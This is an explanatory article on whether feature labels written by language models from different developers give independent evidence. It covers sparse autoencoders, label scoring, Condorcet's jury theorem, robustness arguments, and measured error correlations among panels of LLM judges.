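# Do explainers from different AI developers give independent evidence about what a model's features mean?

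## How language models label features, and why a second developer's model is consulted

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of other language models respond to. A single layer of a modern model can yield tens or hundreds of thousands of these parts, too many for people to go through by hand, so language models both write and check the descriptions. Researchers rely on these descriptions when they examine a model's internals, for instance in a safety audit. The descriptions can be wrong, and nobody has a list of correct ones to compare them with. One proposed safeguard is to have models from several developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others) describe the same part, and to trust the descriptions they agree on. This agreement is weaker evidence that a description is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

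### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activation. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 entries. Researchers first labeled the network's individual units, its neurons, but most neurons are active in several quite different contexts, so a short description rarely fits them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature ideally corresponds to one thing, such as mathematical terms or misspelled words.

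The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active at the token. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on using many features at once. As a result, fewer than one feature in a hundred is typically active on a given input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) studies an SAE that turns the 3,584 numbers of one Gemma-2-9b layer into 16,384 features. Other SAEs have up to 262,144.

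For each feature, the trained SAE provides a numbered direction and a record of when it is active, but no description in words. Someone still has to work out, for example, that feature 10,361 responds to words about absence.

### From texts to a label

The labelling procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons and then scored the explanations. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scaled the method up to millions of SAE features and released the software.

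Paulo and colleagues run the *subject model*, whose features they want to label, over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active, mark the active tokens, and list the activation strengths after each passage. They show these passages to an *explainer*, in their case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a concise description of what the passages have in common, which becomes the feature's *label*. One feature was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimate that labeling a million features this way would cost about $200.

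A second language model, the *scorer*, then uses only the label to predict where the feature is active in new passages. Three versions of this test are common. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. In *detection*, it judges for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Random guessing would score 0 on average in simulation and 0.5 in the other two.

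The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels described those passages well but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Drawing passages from the whole range of activation strengths fixed some of this, but could produce labels too broad to be useful.

Suppose a feature's ten strongest examples are all apologies in customer-service emails ("We are sorry that your parcel arrived late"), but the feature is also active, more weakly, on any refusal, such as a landlord declining to renew a lease or a chatbot declining a request. Three explainers from different developers see those ten examples and write "apologies in customer-service emails", "a company expressing regret to a customer" and "sorry-messages about orders and deliveries". None of these labels mentions refusals, as a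 correct label would. If the scorer's test passages come from the strongest examples and random text, all three labels will still do well. Paulo and colleagues likewise note that a test on the strongest examples alone would not have revealed the weakness of their own narrow labels.

The explainers in use in 2026 come from at least seven developers. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by default and also offers labels by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Recent labels listed on the site also come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Research papers use explainers from a similar range of developers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses only GPT-5, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares a Gemini Flash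 model with GPT-4o mini. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral.

### The missing answer key

A feature's label cannot be checked the way an answer in arithmetic can, because the SAE found the feature without reference to any concept a person had defined. Careful users allow for this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check rather than as ground truth.

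Automatic scores are a useful but partial substitute for an answer key. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against passages, and the ratings correlated moderately with the automatic scores (rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). But a label can score well for reasons other than being good. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had cropped nine in ten of the active passages so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

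This result calls for caution because Chen had to rebuild the marks from the software's code, and the few test items that could reveal whether the scorers were exploiting the shortcut showed no sign of it. The labels also carry information, since on passages without the shortcut, one commercial scorer achieved a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Still, passing the test is weak evidence that a label is true, because a rule can pass it without using the label.

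A label can also be true of a feature and equally true of similar features. "Polite business emails" would separate the apology feature from random web text quite well, but it would also fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) therefore proposes a harder test, in which the scorer must distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate only a similar one. Early labels also had problems. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates.

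There are no known correct labels to check an explainer against, so its habits can be mistaken for facts about the subject model. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one unit of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described mentions of a particular NBA player, runs of repeated numerals, and patterns like ASCII art. The two labels can hardly both be adequate, and neither has a score. If only GPT-4 Turbo had labelled the unit, a visitor to the page would have had no sign that the label was in doubt.

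Researchers may therefore want a second opinion, preferably from another developer's model, in the hope that a panel of different models will cancel out the errors of each. Kim and colleagues take the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interview and researchers treat their consensus as a sign of reliability. Their panel consists of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Software splits each label into phrases, groups phrases of similar meaning, and computes a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each label is a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three match and 1/3 when only two match. The three labels for the apology feature would presumably score close to 1.

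Kim and colleagues call their explainers independent without testing whether they are. They acknowledge that consensus "may reflect shared biases", so they add the three explainers' scores on three automatic tests as a further check. Two of those tests use Llama, which is also one of the explainers, as the scorer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the second developer's model differently, having Qwen and Mistral each write labels and test the other's.

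### Developer, architecture and training pipeline

Two explainers can differ in their *developer*, *architecture* or *training pipeline*. The developer is the company or laboratory that made the model. The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes, and how information passes between tokens. The training pipeline covers the text the model learned from, the human or machine feedback that shaped it afterwards, and any examples of labelling it was given to imitate. People tend to use the developer's name as shorthand for all three, but the name doesn't reliably indicate the architecture or training pipeline.

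Llama, Qwen and Mistral models come from different developers, but the text models in these families are mostly transformers of much the same design. The developers do not publish full lists of their training data, but they all rely heavily on web text, and a company can often get data like a competitor's. For example, Paulo and colleagues used RedPajama-v2, a public collection which they describe as similar in its mix to the training data for Meta's first Llama. If another laboratory trained a standard transformer on that collection, its model would have a different developer but would otherwise differ little from existing models.

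He and colleagues provide a more direct case. They train explainers of a newer type, which receive the feature's direction vᵢ and no example texts. (Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train one on the same principle.) The base models are Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Both first learn to write labels by imitating Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote and which the training treats as "ground-truth". At that stage, a panel made up of the Gemma explainer, the Llama explainer and GPT-4o mini would include models from three developers, but two of them would have been trained to imitate the third's labels. Later rounds of training reward labels that help another model write text that activates the feature. This may well undo some of what the explainers picked up from GPT-4o mini's labels, but how much is an open question.

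GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 share a developer but gave the GPT-2 unit quite different labels. Two models from one company can differ more in how they label features than two models from competing companies.

### Independence given the truth

What the safeguard needs from its explainers is *independence given the truth*. Fix the correct account of a feature, and call it T. Explainers A and B are independent given the truth if

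P(A wrong and B wrong | T) = P(A wrong | T) × P(B wrong | T).

Explainers A and B are independent given the truth if, once the right answer is fixed, learning that A erred does not change the probability that B erred. The condition "given the truth" matters because good explainers should produce similar labels for the same feature. The definition therefore concerns only their errors, not the agreement that comes from both being right.

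Different wording doesn't show that labels are independent. The three labels of the apology feature share few words, but they make the same claim and leave out the same thing. Rewording also often has little effect on a label's score. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels, the simulation and detection scores of individual features stayed fairly stable, with reliability coefficients between 0.82 and 0.93 (1 would mean no change). Fuzzing scores were much less stable, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.27, so a difference between two fuzzing scores may reflect only phrasing.

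Frequent disagreement does not establish independence either. Suppose explainers A and B are each wrong on 80 of 100 features. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 64. If both are instead wrong on 75, and their wrong labels never match, they agree on only 15 features, even though they are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. By contrast, two explainers that are each right on 95 of 100 features, with independent errors, will both be right on about 90, so they will agree nearly all the time. The rate of agreement depends on both accuracy and dependence, so it cannot show by itself whether the explainers are independent.

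A researcher has to know the right answer to tell whether explainers agree because they are all correct or because they all missed the same thing. The omission in the apology example is visible because the example states what the feature responds to. For a real feature, a researcher with the same three labels would see that the three developers' explainers agreed, but could not tell from the labels whether they had found the whole pattern or had all overlooked the refusals.

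## The case for diverse explainers: agreement between them is evidence

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for trusting labels on which explainers agree starts from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. He showed that a group of fallible voters can be right more often than any of its members. Nobody has to know the right answer, but there must be one, and it must not depend on the vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Feature labels meet this condition reasonably well, because whether the apology feature is also active on refusals, for example, depends on the subject model and not on what the explainers write.

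The theorem has three assumptions:

- The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.
- The voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

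where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. P(n) rises as n grows, and it approaches 1.

If each voter is right with probability p = 0.7, all three of three voters are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With nine voters, this rises to about 0.90. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and more tosses make it more likely that the truth comes up most often. When voters are usually wrong, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, compared with 0.4 for a single voter.

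A researcher with a panel sees the votes but not whether the majority is right. The more useful number is therefore the probability that the majority is right, given how the votes fell. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate it for panels of AI models under Condorcet's assumptions. If all K advisers agree, they are right with probability

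1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴷ), where q = 1 − p.

At p = 0.7, the probability that advisers who agree are right is 0.845 for two advisers and 0.927 for three. A divided panel is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If fourteen advisers split eight to six, the majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as for two advisers who agree, because six votes on each side cancel out.

Some disagreement is normal even in a very good panel. If twenty independent advisers are each right with probability 0.9, the majority is almost certain to be right, but Sasahara and colleagues find that at least two advisers will vote for each side about 61% of the time.

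### Many ways to be wrong

Two explainers can be wrong in different ways, unlike two voters choosing between two options, who must agree if both are wrong. An explainer that misreads the apology feature might describe it as polite language, mentions of parcels, the word "sorry" or the opening sentences of emails. If a second explainer errs independently, it will probably give a different wrong description.

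Suppose two explainers each write the correct label with probability 0.7. When they are wrong, they pick one of ten wrong labels with equal probability, so each wrong label has probability 0.03. Then

P(both right) = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

P(same wrong label) = 10 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.009

P(right, given that they agree) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.009) ≈ 0.98

When two explainers agree on a label, it is right about 98% of the time, compared with 70% for one explainer's label and 84.5% when two voters agree on a question with two options. But the explainers agree on only about half of the features. For the other half, the researcher has two conflicting labels and no rule for choosing between them. A third explainer resolves many of these conflicts, as the table shows for the same accuracy and the same ten wrong labels.

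| Rule for accepting a label | Features with an accepted label | Accepted labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One explainer, no check | 100% | 70% |
| Two explainers, both agree | 50% | 98% |
| Three explainers, at least two agree | 81% | 97% |
| Three explainers, all agree | 34% | 99.9% |

These figures depend on how widely the errors spread. With m equally likely wrong labels, two explainers who agree are right with probability

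p² / (p² + q²/m).

At p = 0.7, the probability that an agreed label is right is 0.845 with one possible wrong label, 0.98 with ten and 0.998 with a hundred, if errors are spread evenly. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If one plausible wrong label accounted for half of the errors and nine others split the rest equally, the probability would be 0.95. It also depends on how strictly the researcher judges whether two labels are the same. Software that treats "polite phrases in emails" and "formal business letters" as a match leaves fewer distinct ways of being wrong, so explainers will agree on wrong labels more often. But even if every error fell on the same label, two independent explainers would be right 84.5% of the time when they agreed, compared with 70% for one explainer.

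Agreement can be evidence even if each explainer is wrong most of the time. With p = 0.3 and ten wrong labels, an agreed label is right about 65% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a related result for elections by extending Condorcet's theorem from two options to any number, where the option with the most votes wins. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

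Their calculations also show how much the correct option benefits when errors are scattered. If voters choose the correct option with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright among 51 voters with probability 0.605. If they choose the correct option with probability 0.35 and spread their errors over four wrong options (one with probability 0.2 and three with 0.15), it wins with probability 0.883. The less accurate voters do better because no wrong option comes close to the correct one.

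Nobody runs a panel of 51 explainers, and with eleven voters the two probabilities fall to 0.410 and 0.506. A theorem about what happens as the number of voters grows without limit is of little use to someone with three explainers. The better argument for a panel that small is that independent explainers seldom produce the same wrong label by coincidence.

### When one explainer is worse than another

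Condorcet's theorem also requires all voters to be equally competent. Without that assumption, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another developer's model may be a worse explainer, so adding it for variety can make the majority less accurate. For example, if one voter is right with probability 0.9 and two others are each right with probability 0.6, the majority on a question with two options is right with probability 0.792, which is lower than the best voter's 0.9.

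Requiring agreement is safer here than taking a majority vote. If an explainer with accuracy 0.9 and one with accuracy 0.6 agree, and their errors spread over ten wrong labels, the agreed label is right about 99% of the time. The weaker explainer mostly reduces how often the two agree, to about 54% of features, compared with about 81% for two explainers with accuracy 0.9.

Another remedy is to let weak voters abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a version of the jury theorem in which voters first estimate their own competence and vote only if they are confident enough. Karge suggests that this could reduce confident falsehoods when groups of language models make decisions. But Karge's voters learn how competent they are from feedback on earlier tasks, and explainers can't get such feedback on real features because the correct explanations aren't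 known.

### Agreement between separate methods

All of these calculations assume that the voters err independently. Scientists can make that assumption plausible by reaching the same result with methods that work differently, so that a fault in one would not affect the others. Philosophers of science call a result that holds up across such methods *robust*.

A standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (about 6.02 × 10²³). Around 1910 the French physicist Jean Perrin estimated it from the distribution and jittery movement (Brownian motion) of tiny grains in a liquid. He compared his results with estimates from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay. Most of the dozen or so values fell between 6 and 7 × 10²³. An error in measuring the grains could have spoiled Perrin's own estimates, but it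 could not have affected a count of helium atoms from radium. A faulty method could have produced almost any number, just as a mistaken explainer could write almost any label. If atoms did not exist, it would have been a strange coincidence for so many methods to give nearly the same value, and the agreement persuaded many of the remaining sceptics that atoms were real.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, made a similar argument about mathematical models, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of a population simplifies, so a biologist can't be sure whether a result reflects nature or the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend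 on any one simplification.

Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a broad range of conditions. One model had a few sharply different environments, and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with one gene in two variants. All three supported the claim.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust. According to the standard equation for population growth, a population that can grow faster will have a smaller average size. Another biologist had derived the same result from a model of many predator and prey species, but Levins called the result fragile. The two models look quite different, but they agree because both assume that the same number sets how quickly a small population grows and how quickly an overcrowded one collapses, which may not be true of real populations. Adding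 a term for outside predators to the standard equation can reverse the result.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to any case where scientists use several means to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. The paper's epigraph is a passage in which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recommends reasoning that resembles a cable rather than a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable's fibres can each be slender if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. On this view, several doubtful explainers are enough to support a label if they fail for different reasons.

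Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the means must really be separate. If several models share an assumption, their agreement may result from that assumption rather than from any fact about the world. Levins could see the shared assumption behind his fragile result, but in other cases it may go unnoticed. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports that Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". They also objected that comparing models with one another adds no new observations, so it can confirm a result only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that robust results do have some confirmation once one states them clearly.

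The complaint about observations has less force against explainers. Explainers work from records of when a feature was active, so their labels are attempts to describe data, and in this respect are more like Perrin's measurements than Levins's equations. But the demand for separate means applies to them in full. Perrin could name the different physics behind each estimate and say which faults would affect which estimates. A researcher who consults Llama, GPT and Gemini knows that three different companies made them, but usually can't say which mistakes one model would make and the others would avoid.

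### From juries to panels of language models

The simplest panel is one model that answers the same question several times. Taking the majority answer, a common technique called self-consistency, removes errors that vary between attempts but does little to remove errors the model tends to repeat. For example, if an explainer tends to describe the topic of the passages and miss a prefix that the active words share, it will probably do so on every attempt. The main reason to include models from other developers is that they were trained on a different mix of text and feedback and may not make the same error.

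*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) makes this case for language models as judges. Developers often use a large model to grade other models' answers, but such a judge can favour answers from its own family. Verga and colleagues replaced the large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families, which did better, showed less of this favouritism, and cost less. Those models are long out of date, but the idea of mixing families is still in use. The result is encouraging for panels of explainers, though explainers are harder to check. People can check a judge against their own grades for a sample of answers, but for features they can at best compare a label with example passages, and they may overlook the same things as the explainers.

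Kim and colleagues rely instead on the analogy with qualitative research, treating each explainer as an independent coder. Human coders sort passages of an interview into categories without seeing each other's choices. If they agree, another coder would probably make the same choices, whereas frequent disagreement would mean that the categories depend on who is reading.

The analogy partly supports the safeguard. Comparing coders is a good way to find judgments peculiar to one of them, and this works for explainers whether or not they err independently. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 gave conflicting labels to one GPT-2 unit, so at least one label was inadequate. Agreement is harder to interpret. Researchers who use coders distinguish reliability (others would reach the same result) from validity (the result is correct). Coders who learned from the same teacher can be highly reliable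 and still misread the same passages.

Kim and colleagues guard against such shared biases by testing the labels automatically. Wimsatt's argument would support this over adding a fourth explainer, because the tests involve predicting where a feature is active, while a fourth explainer would only have described the feature again.

Explainers can make correlated errors even when they write their labels separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that voters are independent because they don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret may all have heard the same lying witness, or share a way of thinking that leads them to the same mistake. Explainers from different developers don't see each other's labels either, but when such models are tested on questions with known answers, they get the same ones wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

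## The case against: models of different developers make the same mistakes

When the same influence acts on several voters, their errors usually become positively correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one voter's error makes it more likely that the shared influence was misleading, and so more likely that the others erred too. The harm to a panel depends on the strength of the correlation.

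### Measuring shared errors

Take two explainers, A and B, and a set of features for which somebody knows the correct labels. Mark each explainer's labels right or wrong, and write e_A and e_B for the two error rates. The *error correlation* φ compares how often both are wrong with how often both would be wrong by chance:

φ = (P(both wrong) − e_A × e_B) / √(e_A(1 − e_A) × e_B(1 − e_B))

φ is 0 if the errors of explainers A and B are independent and 1 if A and B are wrong on exactly the same features. Suppose each explainer is wrong on 30 of 100 features. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9. If both are wrong on 17 instead, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.38. A researcher who learns that A is wrong about a feature should then raise the probability that B is wrong from 30% to about 57%.

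φ can be high even when explainers rarely agree. In the earlier example of two explainers that agreed on only 15 of 100 features (each wrong on 80, both wrong on 75), φ is 0.69. φ records only whether each answer is right, so it treats two explainers that make the same mistake like two that make different mistakes about the same feature. Only the same mistake produces false agreement.

### The effective number of votes

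A panel's average vote becomes steadier as the panel grows, but more slowly if the votes are correlated. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s² be its variance. The average of k independent votes has variance s²/k. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the pairs add k(k − 1) covariance terms of φs² each, and the variance of the average becomes

(ks² + k(k − 1)φs²) / k² = s² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

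An independent panel of n voters would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews can be worth far fewer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of language models and found an average φ of 0.391 on the main test. At that value,

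three judges: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) ≈ 1.7 votes

nine judges: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes.

Tripling the panel adds the equivalent of half an independent judge. As k grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less, and n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. This ceiling assumes that each new judge is as correlated with the others as the existing judges are. A judge whose errors overlapped less with theirs would raise it.

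Condorcet's theorem can survive some correlation. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, proved that the average correlation between pairs of voters only has to be low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the majority is right. If every voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, and every pair has the same correlation, their formula reduces to

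(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the effective number of votes. For independent voters, n is the size of the panel, so the minimum approaches 1 as the panel grows. At φ = 0.391, n never passes 2.6, and for voters with p = 0.7 the minimum never passes 0.33.

A majority can be right more often than the guaranteed minimum. For nine independent voters with p = 0.7, the formula guarantees only a 0.63 probability that the majority is right, while the true probability is 0.90. Arrhenius and Markström explain that the bound is loose because it uses only correlations between pairs of voters. Strong correlation removes the guarantee that a large panel will be right, but the panel's actual accuracy depends on more than φ.

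### Why 2.2 votes are not 2.2 jurors

Putting the effective number of votes into Condorcet's formula doesn't give the majority's accuracy, because that number describes the variance of an average. A majority's accuracy also depends on how often three or more voters are wrong together, which correlations between pairs don't determine.

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated how much a majority's accuracy can vary when each voter's accuracy and the correlation between each pair are fixed. Three voters who are each right with probability 0.75, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, amount to 2.1 effective votes. Their majority can be right with any probability from 0.70 to 0.90.

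| Three voters, each right with probability 0.75 | All right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Correlation 0.2, worst case for the majority | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Correlation 0.2, best case for the majority | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the worst case, many errors are shared by exactly two voters, who outvote the third. In the best case, either one voter errs alone and is outvoted, or all three err together. The ranking reverses for a researcher who accepts only unanimous answers, because a unanimous panel is never wrong in the majority's worst case but is wrong 18% of the time (0.10 out of 0.55) in its best case. Two panels with the same accuracy and the same φ can therefore differ greatly in how reliable their unanimous answers are.

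Adding voters can even lower the majority's accuracy while the effective number of votes rises. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a simple model in which this happens. Each voter copies a common adviser (an *opinion leader* in jury theory) with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so a correlation of 0.391 means that each voter copies the leader about 63% of the time.

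Suppose everyone in this model, including the leader, is right with probability 0.7. A majority of three is then right with probability 0.727, and a majority of nine with probability 0.717. As the panel grows further, the probability falls toward 0.70, the same as for a single voter. When the leader is wrong, about 74% of the voters are wrong too, and a larger panel makes it more certain that they form the majority. Karge's version of the theorem still guarantees success for very large panels if the correlation is low enough, but the highest correlation it allows depends on the voters' competence and never exceeds 0.25.

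Language models don't literally copy a leader, and other patterns of error with the same φ would give different results. Someone has to run a real panel on questions with known answers to learn how often it is wrong and how often it is unanimously wrong.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, did this with nine models from seven families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have also written feature labels for Neuronpedia.

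The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the judge might decide whether "A man in a raincoat is walking his dog" implies "It is raining". People often disagree about such pairs, so Kohli used items that each had labels from 100 people and counted the most common label as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI contain such sentence pairs, while in AlphaNLI the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A third of each sample had low human disagreement, a third medium and a third high. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a request.

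Kohli also estimated how accurate the same panel of judges would be if their errors were independent. The simulation used how often each judge confused one answer with another, calculated separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. It drew each judge's vote at random according to those rates, independently of the other judges, and took the majority.

| Dataset | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
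|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On every dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and the panel's accuracy was well below the prediction. The shortfall was 22 percentage points on MNLI. It was smaller where the judges were more accurate, because they had fewer errors to share.

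Unanimous answers matter most for a safeguard that relies on agreement. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers. Kohli expected that independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set.

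The panel's answer was still right more often when the judges were unanimous (90.9% of items) than when they disagreed (63.1%). A user who trusted only unanimous answers would have done much better than one who trusted any single judge, but would still have accepted hundreds of times more errors than expected if the judges made mistakes independently.

Rewording the prompt, reordering the answer options or sampling more randomly made little difference on MNLI, where the panel was worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes, against 2.18 originally. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered, known as *chain-of-thought*, raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. The panel's accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but the experiment did not examine the reasoning itself. The result gives no reason to expect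 that explainers will diverge if each reasons about a feature before explaining it.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes also closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Dawid–Skene, the method closest to a feature-labelling researcher's situation, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. It closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI, but on MNLI its accuracy was 70.7%, worse than a simple majority. Methods of this kind rate judges as more reliable when they agree with the others, so judges that make the same mistakes can be rated as reliable. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave only 72.2% accuracy on MNLI. A method that used the answer key to discount correlated judges closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

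### Pairs from one family and pairs from two

Choosing explainers from several developers may only slightly reduce the errors they share. On MNLI, Kohli found an average error correlation (φ) of 0.389 for pairs of models from different families, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models.

The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The least correlated pair Kohli reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Llama 4 Scout (0.161), also came from different developers. By the formula, Claude and Gemini together count as 1.25 votes, and Gemini and Llama 4 Scout as 1.72. A researcher who knew only that two models had different developers could not tell which of these two pairs they resembled.

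Kohli then kept only the most accurate judge from each family. The remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine and fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven. This implies an average φ of about 0.44, so these seven models from seven developers were as correlated as the two same-developer pairs. Kohli attributes the drop to selecting the best judges, whose errors are concentrated on the same hard items. This is a problem for anyone building a panel of explainers, who would naturally choose the strongest model from each company.

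Only two of the 36 pairs among the nine judges are from the same family, so the estimate for same-family pairs could easily change with another choice of models. The difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was also larger on RewardBench (0.109) than on MNLI (0.047). Sharing a developer may therefore make errors more similar, by an amount that varies with the task. The high correlations between particular models from different developers are stronger evidence, because each is based on 1,000 items. They are enough to refute the assumption that models from different developers make independent errors.

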